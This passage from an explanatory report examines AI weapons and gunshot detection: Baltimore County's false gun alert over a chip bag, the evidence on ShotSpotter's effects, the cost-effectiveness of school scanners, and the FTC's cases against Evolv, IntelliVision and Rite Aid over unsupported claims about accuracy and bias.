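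The district's reviewers correctly dismissed the alert within two minutes, but their decision did not stop the police response. They had canceled the alert in Omnilert's system, while the principal and the school's police officer passed it on outside that system. The report also changed as it was passed on. The software had flagged an object in a picture, but 19 minutes later police were responding to a person with a weapon. That description did not mention that three officials had already looked at the picture and ruled out a gun.

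### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained about the system, and it reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of 16-year-old Taki Allen's hand, not to the chip bag itself. His hand was near his hip or pocket and held an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers." Matthews adds that the object's reflective properties contributed.

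Five people from the school system and ten from the police department received the alert. The district's procedure gave the decision to its central safety staff and sent copies to principals only "for awareness". But the principal's copy had a link to the video, and the procedure did not prevent her from acting on it. She opened the link on her phone, paused the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that zooming in could cause a user to overlook the text message announcing a cancellation.

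The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff, and heard from police that they had cleared the grounds. The lawsuit alleges that she took no steps to check whether the alert was still active. Trying to contact safety staff would be such a step, so the two accounts conflict unless she did so only after contacting the school's police officer.

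The district said it had trained principals and other administrators in person before switching the system on. It supplied no attendance logs, so the investigators couldn't confirm this. They also found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training. Without the logs, the district can't show that the principal knew her copy was for information only, although the training may have taken place.

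The office recommended that the district:

- review how many people receive alerts;
- have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format; and
- hold training twice a year for executive staff and police.

Sending alerts to fewer people reduces the chance that one of them sets off a police response to a false alarm, but raises the chance that everyone overlooks a real gun. If the district sent 5,000 false alerts to 15 people each, and each person wrongly acted on only one in 10,000, there would still be seven or eight mistaken police responses.

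The app might have made the cancellation easier to see, but the precinct would still not have known about it. On its page *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, addresses this more directly by recommending that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before sending officers. The group represents one side in the case, but the proposal is sound regardless. In a real attack, the check would delay the response by a few seconds.

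The district said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations and that it retrained all administrators and its police partners in November. On November 7, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, the system reported a possible gun at Parkville High School in the same district. Police responded and found no threat, and students were relocated, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Review did not prevent the police response, whether reviewers had approved the alert or someone had again bypassed them.

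### The disagreement about bias

Some complaints to the inspector general claimed that the software targets students of color. Allen and the other three students are Black. The inspector general's office found that the software "did not show any bias" because it analyzes a moving object and doesn't use a person's race or gender.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, told The Baltimore Banner that he still believed racial bias had played a part. He doubted that the technology works well on dark-skinned people. He also asked whether the principal would have called the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white.

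The office's reasoning doesn't settle either point. Software that has no information about race can still make more mistakes with one group, for example if a dark object stands out less clearly against dark skin in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing false alert rates for students with different skin tones, and The Baltimore Banner mentions no such comparison. Davis's question about the principal concerns a human decision, so examining the software couldn't answer it. None of this shows that bias caused the Kenwood alert, and a single incident couldn't show that.

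### "The program did what it was supposed to do"

Superintendent Myriam Rogers defended the system, saying it "is based on human verification" and had done its job. Omnilert also said the technology had worked as intended. Police said their officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had at the time.

This defense has some merit. If Omnilert's reviewers wrongly dismiss a gun, the district gets no alert, so it makes sense for them to forward doubtful images. The district's staff quickly rejected this one. The system would have worked well if it had ended with their decision.

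But schools buy gun detection to bring police when there is a gun, so the police response is part of what they are buying. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, made a similar point when he said that really bad events have "multiple failure points". He later praised the district and the police for their review and said they had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. The joint statement gives no details of those cases, so outsiders can't compare them with what happened at Kenwood.

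### How people respond to automated warnings

Reviewers can trust a false alert, or dismiss a real one because so many others were false. Psychologists have studied both mistakes in laboratories.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their gauges showed it was wrong.

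In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, some true and some false. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so when most alarms were false, they ignored most of them.

The laboratory participants were students, who had less at stake than trained security staff. A reviewer with a clear picture also doesn't have to guess from an alarm's past record. People don't always defer to software, since three officials at Kenwood overruled an alert that allegedly gave a 90% probability of a gun. Still, fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's schools required a call to police, so the staff who receive them get constant practice at dismissing alerts. Their quick cancellation at Kenwood was correct,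 but it doesn't show that they would recognize a real gun as reliably. A district could test this by mixing staged images of real guns into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they dismiss.

### What review could not do at Antioch

Reviewers see only what the software flags. In the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Omnilert's software flagged nothing, so nobody had an alert to review.

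Omnilert and the school district explain this differently. Omnilert told Undark that the gun was never in view of a camera running the detection software. Sean Braisted, a district spokesman, said after the shooting that the attacker had not been close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading, according to Luis A. (2026), in *Un superviviente de un tiroteo escolar demanda a la empresa*. If no camera running the software had a view of the gun, a district could reduce the risk by running it on more cameras. If a camera did have a view but the gun was too far away, adding the software to more cameras might not help, and buyers would need to know the distance at which it stops working.

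The speed of human review would have been a problem even if the software had flagged the gun. The attacker fired ten shots in 17 seconds, while the district reviewers at Kenwood took one to two minutes to decide. Unless he had shown the gun well before he fired, a review at that pace would have ended after the shooting did. Police could still have learned of the attack sooner. But a school that wants careful review to protect students from false alarms has to accept a slower response to real guns. A vendor that promises both careful review and a fast response should have to show the timings.

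### What the two lawsuits allege

A student wounded at Antioch sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that resold the software to the district, in May 2026. In 2023, Nashville's school board had approved a contract worth more than $1 million. As Luis A. describes the complaint, it alleges that Omnilert failed to disclose limits, such as distance and lighting, that it knew or should have known about. It also cites claims from Omnilert's website, archived a few days before the attack, that allegedly suggested the product could help prevent such tragedies.

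The Kenwood students sued in November 2026. Much of their complaint concerns the people who handled the alert, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). It alleges that Omnilert's reviewers missed an obvious error, that the district lacked adequate procedures for canceled alerts, and that police stopped and searched the students unlawfully. It also challenges Omnilert's marketing, which promised "reliable 24x7 monitoring" and software that can tell guns from phones and hand tools. The students want damages and a court order barring the district and the county from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

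The complaint goes further in places, alleging that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). That looks too strong, since the district had a procedure and its safety staff followed it. The district's own timeline is consistent with the narrower claim that the procedure did not stop a canceled alert from reaching police. Omnilert said it was "truly sorry" for the fear the students and their families experienced, but declined to comment on the lawsuit. No court has ruled on the allegations in either case.

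### Testing the whole chain

Camera gun detection helps a school only if a camera running the software has a view of the gun, the software flags it, reviewers confirm it, and the message reaches someone who acts on it. Suppose the cameras cover 80% of the places where someone might draw a gun, the software flags 90% of the guns in view, reviewers confirm 95% of those, and 95% of confirmed alerts reach police in usable form. Police would then get a usable alert for about 65% of guns (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95), even though the vendor could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate.

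Even if reviewers confirmed every gun the software flagged, that 65% would rise only to about 68%, because reviewers never see the guns that the cameras or the software miss. Review can greatly reduce false alarms, but only if a dismissal reaches everyone who received the alert and anyone they told.

Testing the software alone measures only one of the four numbers, but a drill could measure the others. A tester could carry a replica gun past cameras in different parts of the building, with police told in advance and no students present, and record which cameras produce an alert, who confirms it and how long the message takes to reach a dispatcher. To check for the failure at Kenwood, the tester would send a false alert after school hours, have the safety staff cancel it, and then ask the principal, the school's police officer and the precinct whether they think there is a gun.

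## Do the systems make schools and cities safer?

A detector can find guns reliably and still leave people no safer. A student who expects a scanner at the main entrance can get a classmate to open a side door, as happened in Dallas, or wait for a rival on the way home. A gunman who draws in front of a camera may finish shooting before anyone can reach him.

A detector can also make people safer without finding anything, if students who know about it leave their weapons at home. School officials often credit scanners with deterrence, and they may be right, but a school can't confirm it from its scanner records, which would list no weapons whether the scanner deterred every armed student or missed every one.

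To find out whether a system reduces harm, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. A convincing study compares violence before and after the purchase, both in places that bought the system and in similar places that didn't. Without the second group, the comparison can mislead, because violence rises and falls for many reasons and buyers often act after an unusually violent year, when violence would probably have fallen anyway. The study also needs enough violent incidents to tell an effect from chance. It should count injuries and deaths rather than reports of gunfire, because gunshot sensors increase the number of reports.

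### Gunshot detection in Kansas City and Chicago

Gunshot detection has the strongest evidence, because large cities have thousands of shootings to count. Doucette and colleagues studied 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant change in gun homicides, murder arrests or weapons arrests after ShotSpotter arrived. But sensors rarely cover a whole county, as Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*. If the covered neighborhoods had 10% of a county's gun homicides and the sensors prevented a fifth of those, the county's total would fall by only 2%, which a county-level study would probably miss.

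With federal funding, Piza and his team studied the covered areas themselves. Kansas City, Missouri, installed ShotSpotter across 3.5 square miles in October 2012. The team compared streets there with a weighted mix of streets elsewhere in the city that had followed the same crime trends before the installation. Chicago expanded its coverage in stages, from about 3 square miles in 2012 to about 100 by May 2018, so the team analyzed each stage separately and combined the results. Data for both cities ran through 2019.

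| Outcome | Kansas City | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Final approach to reported gunfire, alerts vs. 911 calls | 267 vs. 391 seconds | 139 vs. 149 seconds |
| Evidence | 30% more ballistic evidence in the covered area | Guns 45% more likely to be recovered after fatal shootings |
| Shooting cases solved | No significant change | No significant change |
| Shootings | No significant change | 15.6 more fatal and 77.5 more nonfatal |

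The response times start when a patrol car first comes within 500 meters, so they leave out the wait for a free officer and most of the drive. The full response can take much longer. According to City Journal, Chicago police in 2024 took more than ten minutes on average to reach shootings after either an alert or a 911 call, though they arrived sooner after alerts.

The extra evidence in Kansas City seems to have come mainly from gunfire that hit nobody. In shootings with victims, the sensors made no significant difference to the evidence police collected. That may be why more shell casings did not lead to more solved shootings.

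Residents of the covered part of Kansas City also made 22% fewer calls about shots fired. That could mean less gunfire, or that people stopped calling because they expected the sensors to alert the police. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, SoundThinking favors the second explanation for Pittsburgh, where 911 calls fell by half after the city installed ShotSpotter. If the company is right, a drop in calls is poor evidence of a drop in shootings.

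The increase in Chicago's shootings is hard to attribute to the microphones because the city installed them first in its most violent districts, after a surge in gun violence in 2016, and the comparison areas may not have been similar enough. A later analysis that compared whole police districts found no significant effect on shootings, but 11% more gun recoveries.

Some studies of other cities are more favorable. Dennis Mares, a criminologist at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, found 46% fewer gun assaults in the covered part of Cincinnati than in comparison areas. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, he and a colleague found 24% fewer aggravated assaults and homicides, and estimated a return of $15 to $25 for every dollar spent. But Mares's study of St. Louis found no significant change in violent crime, and in Wilmington, Delaware, homicides and shootings rose after the city expanded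 its system and linked it to cameras.

The closest thing to a randomized trial took place in Philadelphia, with sensors from another vendor. Researchers assigned sensors to 17 camera sites, partly at random, and compared them with 17 sites without sensors over eight months. Police responses to gunshot incidents rose by 259% around the sensors, but confirmed gun crimes did not rise significantly.

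Cities are still buying gunshot detection systems. In December 2026, Phoenix's council voted 8–1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on a rival system called FireFLY (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*). The police department's own evaluation found that response times in the covered areas fell from 18 minutes to 12. Crime fell there too, but a police commander acknowledged that too much else had changed to credit the sensors.

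### Does faster help save gunshot victims?

SoundThinking argues that ShotSpotter should be judged by whether it detects unreported gunfire and gets help to the scene sooner, not by crime rates. That is a reasonable standard for a device that reacts only after someone has fired. Victims can bleed to death within minutes, so faster help could save lives even if the number of shootings stayed the same.

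The company's best evidence is an estimate that the University of Chicago Crime Lab published in a September 2024 op-ed. Researchers compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between police districts with and without ShotSpotter. After the system went live, the share of victims who died was about four percentage points lower on the covered side, against an overall rate of 17%. Applied to the 2,124 shootings in covered districts in 2023, that difference would mean about 85 lives saved a year. A Chicago Tribune editorial, which the Minneapolis Star Tribune ran as *Keep ShotSpotter. New data from Chicago leaves no doubt* (2024), called this "determinative evidence". But the researchers gave the effect only a "3-in-4 chance" of being real, well short of the usual 95% confidence standard.

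Chicago's police records also make it hard to believe that ShotSpotter saves 85 lives a year. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025) reports that officers aided 160 gunshot victims after ShotSpotter alerts from January to late September 2024, and that somebody had also called 911 in all but eight cases. At that rate, officers would aid about 220 victims a year. The sensors would have to save nearly two in five of them, mostly by alerting police a minute or two before a 911 call. Ambulance crews may have helped other victims whom the police records don't count, so the figures don't rule out a smaller benefit.

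A study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey, measured survival directly. Police arrived in 3.7 minutes on average after an alert, compared with 5.4 minutes without one. They drove 36% of victims to the hospital after an alert, compared with 4% without an alert. Death rates did not differ significantly, but with 627 shootings, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. It therefore doesn't refute the Crime Lab's estimate, though it does show that a faster response doesn't prove that more victims survive.

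### Slower help for everyone else

Officers searching a street for shell casings after a ShotSpotter alert can't answer another call. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) measured this effect in Chicago, where 12 of 22 police districts received ShotSpotter at different times. For 911 calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

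According to their 2024 draft, ShotSpotter led to about 70 dispatches a day, each of which occupied roughly three officers for 20 minutes. That adds up to about 75 officer-hours a day, or the full working time of some 15 officers. Dispatch delays grew by 27% on days with few officers on duty, compared with 14% on better-staffed days, which supports the explanation that alerts were taking up officers' time. The records lacked almost half of the arrival times, but the dispatch times were complete.

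SoundThinking's argument that minutes matter applies to these callers too. According to the draft, police took about a minute longer to reach medical emergencies, where ambulance crews sometimes have to wait for officers to make the scene safe. Any lives ShotSpotter saves among gunshot victims must be weighed against lives lost to such delays, and no study has compared the two.

Chicago switched its sensors off in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* claims that police then reached urgent calls unrelated to gunfire 4.2 minutes faster in the areas that had lost them. SoundThinking objected that this compared a summer with the following winter, and that response times had also improved by two minutes elsewhere. Both objections are sound, but the project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, and found that response times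 improved by 2.36 minutes in the former ShotSpotter areas and 1.10 minutes in the others. The gap of about a minute and a quarter is what we would expect if the alerts had been slowing officers down, although the two sets of neighborhoods differ in many other ways.

Homicides fell by 32% in the former ShotSpotter areas over the same period. According to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026), Mayor Brandon Johnson hailed the analysis as proof that the city was right to drop the system, but the sociologist Robert Vargas, who wrote it, told a council committee that it was not meant to "establish definitive causation". Chicago had also expanded its violence prevention programs. The feared surge in killings did not happen, but the sensors could still have prevented a small number of deaths, which would be hard to detect within such a large drop.

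### Why schools have so little evidence

No independent study shows that AI weapons detection has prevented a school shooting. A guard who takes a loaded gun from a student may well have prevented one. But many students who bring a gun to school never intend to fire it there, so a district can't count every gun it finds as a shooting prevented.

Research on ordinary metal detectors is older but still sparse. In 2011, Hankin, Hertz and Simon reviewed 15 years of it for the Journal of School Health and found only seven suitable studies. In one, about 8% of students at schools with metal detectors said they had carried a weapon in school, compared with 14% at other schools. Students at schools with detectors were no less likely to carry weapons elsewhere or to get into fights. This is modest evidence that detectors keep some weapons out of school buildings. Other studies in the review suggested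 that detectors can make students feel less safe, although Apalachee students told Georgia legislators that theirs had reassured them. Whether detectors reassure or alarm students may depend on whether their school has been attacked.

Visible security may also affect learning. Undark describes a 2022 paper from Johns Hopkins and Washington University in St. Louis that linked heavier school surveillance, including metal detectors and cameras, to lower math scores and fewer students going to college. Schools with more violence tend to install more security, and violence harms learning, so the link doesn't prove that surveillance lowers scores. But the link is still a reason to measure such effects before assuming that a scanner does no harm.

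School shootings are so rare that a single district has almost no chance of measuring whether a system prevents them. Suppose one school in 10,000 has a fatal attack each year, which would be about ten attacks a year among the roughly 100,000 public schools in the United States. A district with 50 schools would expect one attack every 200 years. Ten years without a fatal attack would be the most likely result whether or not the district bought a system.

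Researchers would struggle to detect an effect on attacks even with a national study. To have a good chance of detecting a 50% reduction, they would need about 45 attacks in the schools without the system. At the assumed rate, that would mean following 45,000 schools with the system and 45,000 without it for ten years. Studies of more common outcomes, such as weapon carrying reported in anonymous surveys or injuries from fights, would need far fewer schools.

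### "If it saves one life"

Supporters often say that a system is worth any price if it prevents one death. In a large city, preventing one death a year can justify the cost even in a standard cost-benefit analysis. Federal agencies value a prevented death at around $13 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules, and ShotSpotter cost Chicago roughly $10 million a year. VerBruggen similarly notes that many studies have margins of error too wide to rule out a benefit of that size.

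But this assumes that the system saves one more life than are lost to delays it causes elsewhere, and that the city couldn't save more lives with the same money. Researchers have tested the effect on survival of at least one other measure in Chicago. UChicago Medicine's *Study shows trauma center makes a lifesaving difference* describes an analysis of more than 45,000 firearm incidents from 2010 to 2024, which linked the trauma center that opened on the South Side in 2018 to fewer deaths among gunshot victims nearby. A trauma center costs far more than a set of microphones, so the analysis doesn't show which saves more lives per dollar.

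For an average school, the expense is much harder to justify. If one school in 10,000 has a fatal attack each year and each attack kills three people, the average school can expect 0.0003 deaths a year. At $13 million per life, a system that prevented all of these deaths would be worth about $3,900 a year. Camera software for 100 cameras costs at least $10,000 a year at Maryland's prices, and three new staff for a scanner entrance cost $246,000. Staff would also search thousands of students a year because of false alarms.

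The calculation leaves out injuries, trauma and ordinary fights in which someone might have pulled a knife. Including them would raise the value of a working system. Risk also varies between schools. At a school with ten times the average risk, camera software that prevented a quarter of the deaths would be worth about $9,750 a year, close to the lowest price. A district could reasonably justify buying it there if it had evidence of that effect.

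Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a computer scientist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Undark that people who ask "What's the harm?" overlook the feeling of being watched and the money taken from measures that might work better. Gwinnett County's schools in Georgia are reportedly spending about $20 million on Evolv scanners. At Maryland's average of $82,000 per employee, the same sum would pay for 24 counselors for ten years. Hiring counselors wouldn't require searching anyone's bag, but the district would also need evidence that they reduce violence.

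## What did the FTC's actions against misleading claims change?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that misleads buyers about its product. In 2023 and 2024 it brought cases against Evolv, the face recognition vendor IntelliVision, and Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition on its customers.

### How the law judges a claim

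Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable buyers about something that matters to their decision. Companies must also be able to substantiate every such claim, according to the law firm Venable (2024). The evidence must exist when the company makes the claim. A vendor that advertises a 95% detection rate without adequate evidence therefore breaks the law even if a later test shows a 95% rate.

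Under this rule, the FTC doesn't have to prove how many weapons a scanner misses if it can show that the vendor lacked support for its claims. But vendors don't need the agency's approval before selling a scanner. One that misses half of all knives can be legal to sell if the vendor is honest about it. The FTC also tends to act after buyers have signed. When it sued Evolv in November 2024, the newest contracts covered by the settlement were already 17 months old.

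### What the FTC alleged against Evolv

The FTC filed its complaint against Evolv in federal court in Massachusetts on November 26, 2024, together with a settlement the company had signed in September. All five commissioners voted to bring the case. According to the FTC, Evolv's scanners were then in more than 800 schools in 40 states, and schools made up half of the company's business.

The complaint had two counts, the first about how well the scanner worked and the second about Evolv's description of the NCS4 test as independent. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that Evolv also claimed to screen visitors ten times faster than metal detectors and made similar claims about testing by US and UK government agencies.

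| What Evolv advertised | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects all weapons | It did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings |
| It ignores harmless items, so nobody has to empty their pockets | It raised alarms on laptops, binders and water bottles |
| It cuts labor costs by up to 70% | Evolv told schools they might need extra staff and conveyor belts |
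| A "fully independent third party" validated it | Evolv helped design the test and remove bad results from the report |

The first two claims are hardest to defend together because a sensitivity setting that improves one result worsens the other. Ferguson, then a commissioner, summarized the allegation that the system lost much of its promised advantage over metal detectors at the settings that could detect weapons more reliably. A buyer who read both claims would expect good detection and few false alarms at the same time.

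The complaint also challenged Evolv's use of the term AI. According to Dori, a technology lawyer, the complaint called the difference between "weapons detection" and metal detection "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metal. The scanners do sense only metal, but this description may understate the software, which tries to distinguish one metal object from another. Rachel Greenstadt, a computer scientist at New York University, told Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, that the hype exceeds what such systems can do but that "those gains are real".

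Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no fine. It says the case concerned past marketing, not whether the scanners are useful. The company is right that the FTC did not order it to change or withdraw the scanners, but the marketing was about their performance, which the FTC alleged fell short. The case ended without a trial, so no court tested the evidence for either view.

### What evidence Evolv must now have

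A judge signed the settlement on December 5, 2024, which made it a binding court order. The text, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, screening speed, labor costs, test results or its use of AI unless they are not misleading and it has "Competent and Reliable Evidence" for them. The order defines this as tests, studies or other evidence that:

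- draws on the expertise of professionals in the relevant field;
- comes from qualified people who conducted and evaluated the work objectively; and
- uses methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable.

Evolv must have enough evidence to show that the claim is true, and must weigh it against everything else that is reliably known, so it can't pick one good result and ignore several bad ones. The order lists detecting weapons, ignoring harmless items, and doing both together as separate claims. Evolv therefore needs evidence for the combination too, which in practice should mean measuring both error rates at the same setting. The order covers any product Evolv sells, including its camera gun detection software.

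This is a much higher standard than most school tenders set, but it leaves gaps for buyers. The evidence doesn't have to come from an independent test, so Evolv can use its own engineers if they are qualified and objective. The order sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require Evolv to show its evidence to customers. The FTC can demand documents within 14 days, interview willing employees and pose as a customer, but the order gives school boards none of these powers.

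The order also gives Evolv a reason to make vaguer claims. Cera and Koppelman describe how the company had already changed its slogans after critical reporting by IPVM, from promising to "end the active shooter and terrorist threat" to "creating safer experiences". The newer slogan is less likely to mislead anyone about knives, but it contains no claim that a test could contradict. When Evolv (2024) announced the settlement, it cited its SAFETY Act designation, which isn't evidence of a detection rate either.

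The FTC can sometimes order corrective advertising when a ban on future claims would not undo the impression left by earlier ones, according to an outline of advertising law by ANA (2025), an advertisers' trade group. Evolv's order doesn't require corrective advertising, and the company had to notify only the schools that could cancel their contracts.

### Which schools could cancel

The right to cancel covered schools and districts that had contracted for Evolv Express between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023. The order then excluded any that had:

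- run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying;
- bought 15 or more scanners; or
- contracted for and deployed additional scanners more than 45 days after first using them at a school.

Utica bought its scanners in March 2022, months before the stabbing there and apparently weeks too early to qualify for cancellation. Evolv told investors that customers who could cancel accounted for about 4% of its recurring revenue.

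The order includes no reasons for the exclusions, which may simply reflect bargaining. But two of them make sense if experience corrects a false impression, because a district that has used a scanner for a month, or has already bought one and wants more, is no longer relying only on the advertisements.

A 30-day pilot can test some claims. In the earlier example of a school with 1,500 students, the scanner raised 75 false alarms a day. Over the pilot's 21 or so school days, staff would see almost 1,600 false alarms. They would also learn how long the lines were and how many people each lane needed, so they would probably notice if Evolv had exaggerated its labor savings.

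A pilot doesn't correct a false claim about detection in the same way. The example school would expect only 0.6 guns in 21 days, so a scanner that catches 90% of guns and one that catches 45% would most likely look identical, with each finding one gun or none. Only a pilot with planted weapons could show the difference. The order excluded districts whether or not they had run one, so it treated 30 days of ordinary use as enough to correct the deception, even though that would rarely reveal it.

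The exclusion for large buyers is harder to justify. A district with 15 scanners may have more staff and better lawyers than one with three, but the Lockport and Baltimore cases suggest that spending millions doesn't guarantee careful testing. Contracts with large buyers also put the most money at stake for both the buyers and Evolv.

### Why the schools got no refunds

A school that canceled stopped owing future fees but did not get back what it had already paid, because of a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a court for an injunction, and for decades the agency had also used it to recover money for consumers. The justices unanimously held that an injunction can only restrain present or future violations. Under Section 19, a court can still order refunds and undo contracts, but in an ordinary deception case the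 FTC must first win an administrative order and then prove that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

The FTC brought the Evolv case under Section 13(b). Two Republican commissioners supported the complaint but disagreed about whether that section allowed the FTC to give schools the right to cancel. Holyoak (2024) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that it did not. Evolv's contracts ran for several years and did not let customers cancel, so a school that left early would normally have owed every remaining payment. She wrote that canceling that debt rewrote the contract and effectively gave the school a refund. She compared it to a car dealership that tricks a buyer into an extended warranty. The FTC could order the dealership to stop lying, but she doubted that the Supreme Court would let it use an injunction to undo the sale.

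Ferguson replied that the violation was ongoing because Evolv was still holding schools to contracts it had allegedly won by deception. He argued that undoing a contract traditionally also means returning the buyer's money, whereas this order only stopped Evolv from collecting more. Even so, he thought the FTC was "on the very edge of its authority".

Ferguson's distinction between past and future payments is coherent but produces odd results. If Evolv had misled two districts in the same way, the one that paid annually could avoid years of fees, while the one that had paid in advance would gain almost nothing. Because Evolv agreed to the order, the court didn't have to resolve the disagreement between Ferguson and Holyoak. Another vendor could refuse to settle and make Holyoak's argument, so schools can't count on getting the same right to cancel in a future case.

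### Why 60 of 65 customers stayed

The cancellation period had closed by March 2025. Evolv (2025) reported that 65 customers with 237 scanners had been eligible. Five of them canceled, giving up 24 scanners that brought the company about $445,000 a year, and all five asked to keep using the scanners until the end of the school year. Four other eligible customers added a total of ten scanners. Evolv has since counted more than 1,900 school buildings using its scanners, which is more than double the figure in the FTC's complaint if the FTC counted schools in the same way.

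Customer satisfaction probably explains part of this. Lawrence Fernandez, security head for the schools in Madera, California, told Cera and Koppelman that he had police walk through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable" before he was convinced. He also said Evolv had been open about small knives getting through at lower settings. The school district in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, said its staff regularly tested the equipment and that the results exceeded expectations. Testing with real weapons is the right method, but neither district reported how many weapons the scanners detected and missed. A fund affiliated with the article's publisher held Evolv shares, which gave the publisher a financial interest in good news about the company.

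Staff can be satisfied with a scanner that makes many mistakes. Cera and Koppelman obtained records from Dorchester County, Maryland, that show 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months. Only 123 of the alerts were for real weapons, so 23% of scans set off a false alarm. Administrators complained about the false alarms in their emails but still defended the system, and one wrote that "doing nothing was NOT an option."

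That email also suggests that some districts were afraid to remove a safeguard. An administrator will rarely face blame for keeping a mediocre scanner but certainly will for removing one a month before a shooting, and this incentive doesn't depend on the scanner's detection rate.

Money already spent may also have influenced districts, although it shouldn't affect a decision about future fees. The five canceled contracts brought Evolv about $18,500 per scanner per year, slightly more than the one-time price of the cheaper walk-through detector in Maryland's survey. Many districts could therefore have afforded to buy other machines, but running them could be harder because slower screening requires more lanes and staff. Utica, for example, had cited cost when it kept most of its scanners.

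The design of the offer also favored keeping the contract. Schools had 60 days from receiving the notice, in the middle of a school year, to cancel, and their contracts continued if they did nothing. The notice said that the FTC had sued Evolv and that, according to the agency, some of the company's marketing claims were misleading. It did not say which claims or give detection or false alarm rates, so superintendents learned nothing new from it about their scanners.

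All of these explanations fit the 92% retention rate, so it is weak evidence that the scanners detect weapons well. It is better evidence that a right to cancel has little effect by itself. If each school had also received the full NCS4 report, including the results for large knives, more might have canceled, and the rest would at least have made an informed choice.

### IntelliVision and the claim of zero bias

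In December 2024, a week after the Evolv case, the FTC accused IntelliVision of making unsupported claims about its face recognition software. The company had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. It also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. Variants can help software cope with different lighting or angles, but they don't add new people, so they do little to show that it works equally well for everyone.

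The FTC approved the final order by five votes to none, and it runs for 20 years. IntelliVision may not make claims about accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing" of the technology. This requirement is somewhat stricter than the one in Evolv's order, which also allows analyses, research and "other evidence". IntelliVision must keep records of its tests, but buyers have no right to see them. Buyers of face recognition can often check a vendor's claims against NIST's public evaluations. There is no equivalent for entrance scanners.

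### Rite Aid and the duty to test before use

The FTC held Rite Aid responsible for what happened to customers when it used face recognition, although the company did not sell the technology. Rite Aid used it in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, sometimes matching a shopper to someone whose alleged offense had taken place thousands of miles away. Employees who believed the alerts followed shoppers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. False matches were more likely at stores in Black and Asian neighborhoods than in white ones.

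Much of the complaint was about evidence. Rite Aid allegedly did not test the system's accuracy before using it or ask either of its two vendors whether anyone else had. It also allegedly did not track false matches afterward, let staff add poor-quality photographs to the database, and did not properly train them to expect errors. The December 2023 settlement banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company must have safeguards for any other automated biometric system it uses to track people or flag them as security risks, and must stop using any whose risks it can't control. Rite Aid paid no fine either. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive, a trade publication, that the 2021 Supreme Court decision had taken away one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money.

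Several school districts have made mistakes similar to Rite Aid's. Lockport switched on face recognition after learning that its vendor's claims about bias were doubtful, and Baltimore County had no individual training for the people who received gun alerts. The FTC Act mainly covers businesses, so the agency probably couldn't act against a public school district that behaved like Rite Aid. A district can still use the Rite Aid complaint as a checklist, since it describes what the FTC considered careless in an organization that acts on AI alerts.

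### FTC policy since 2025

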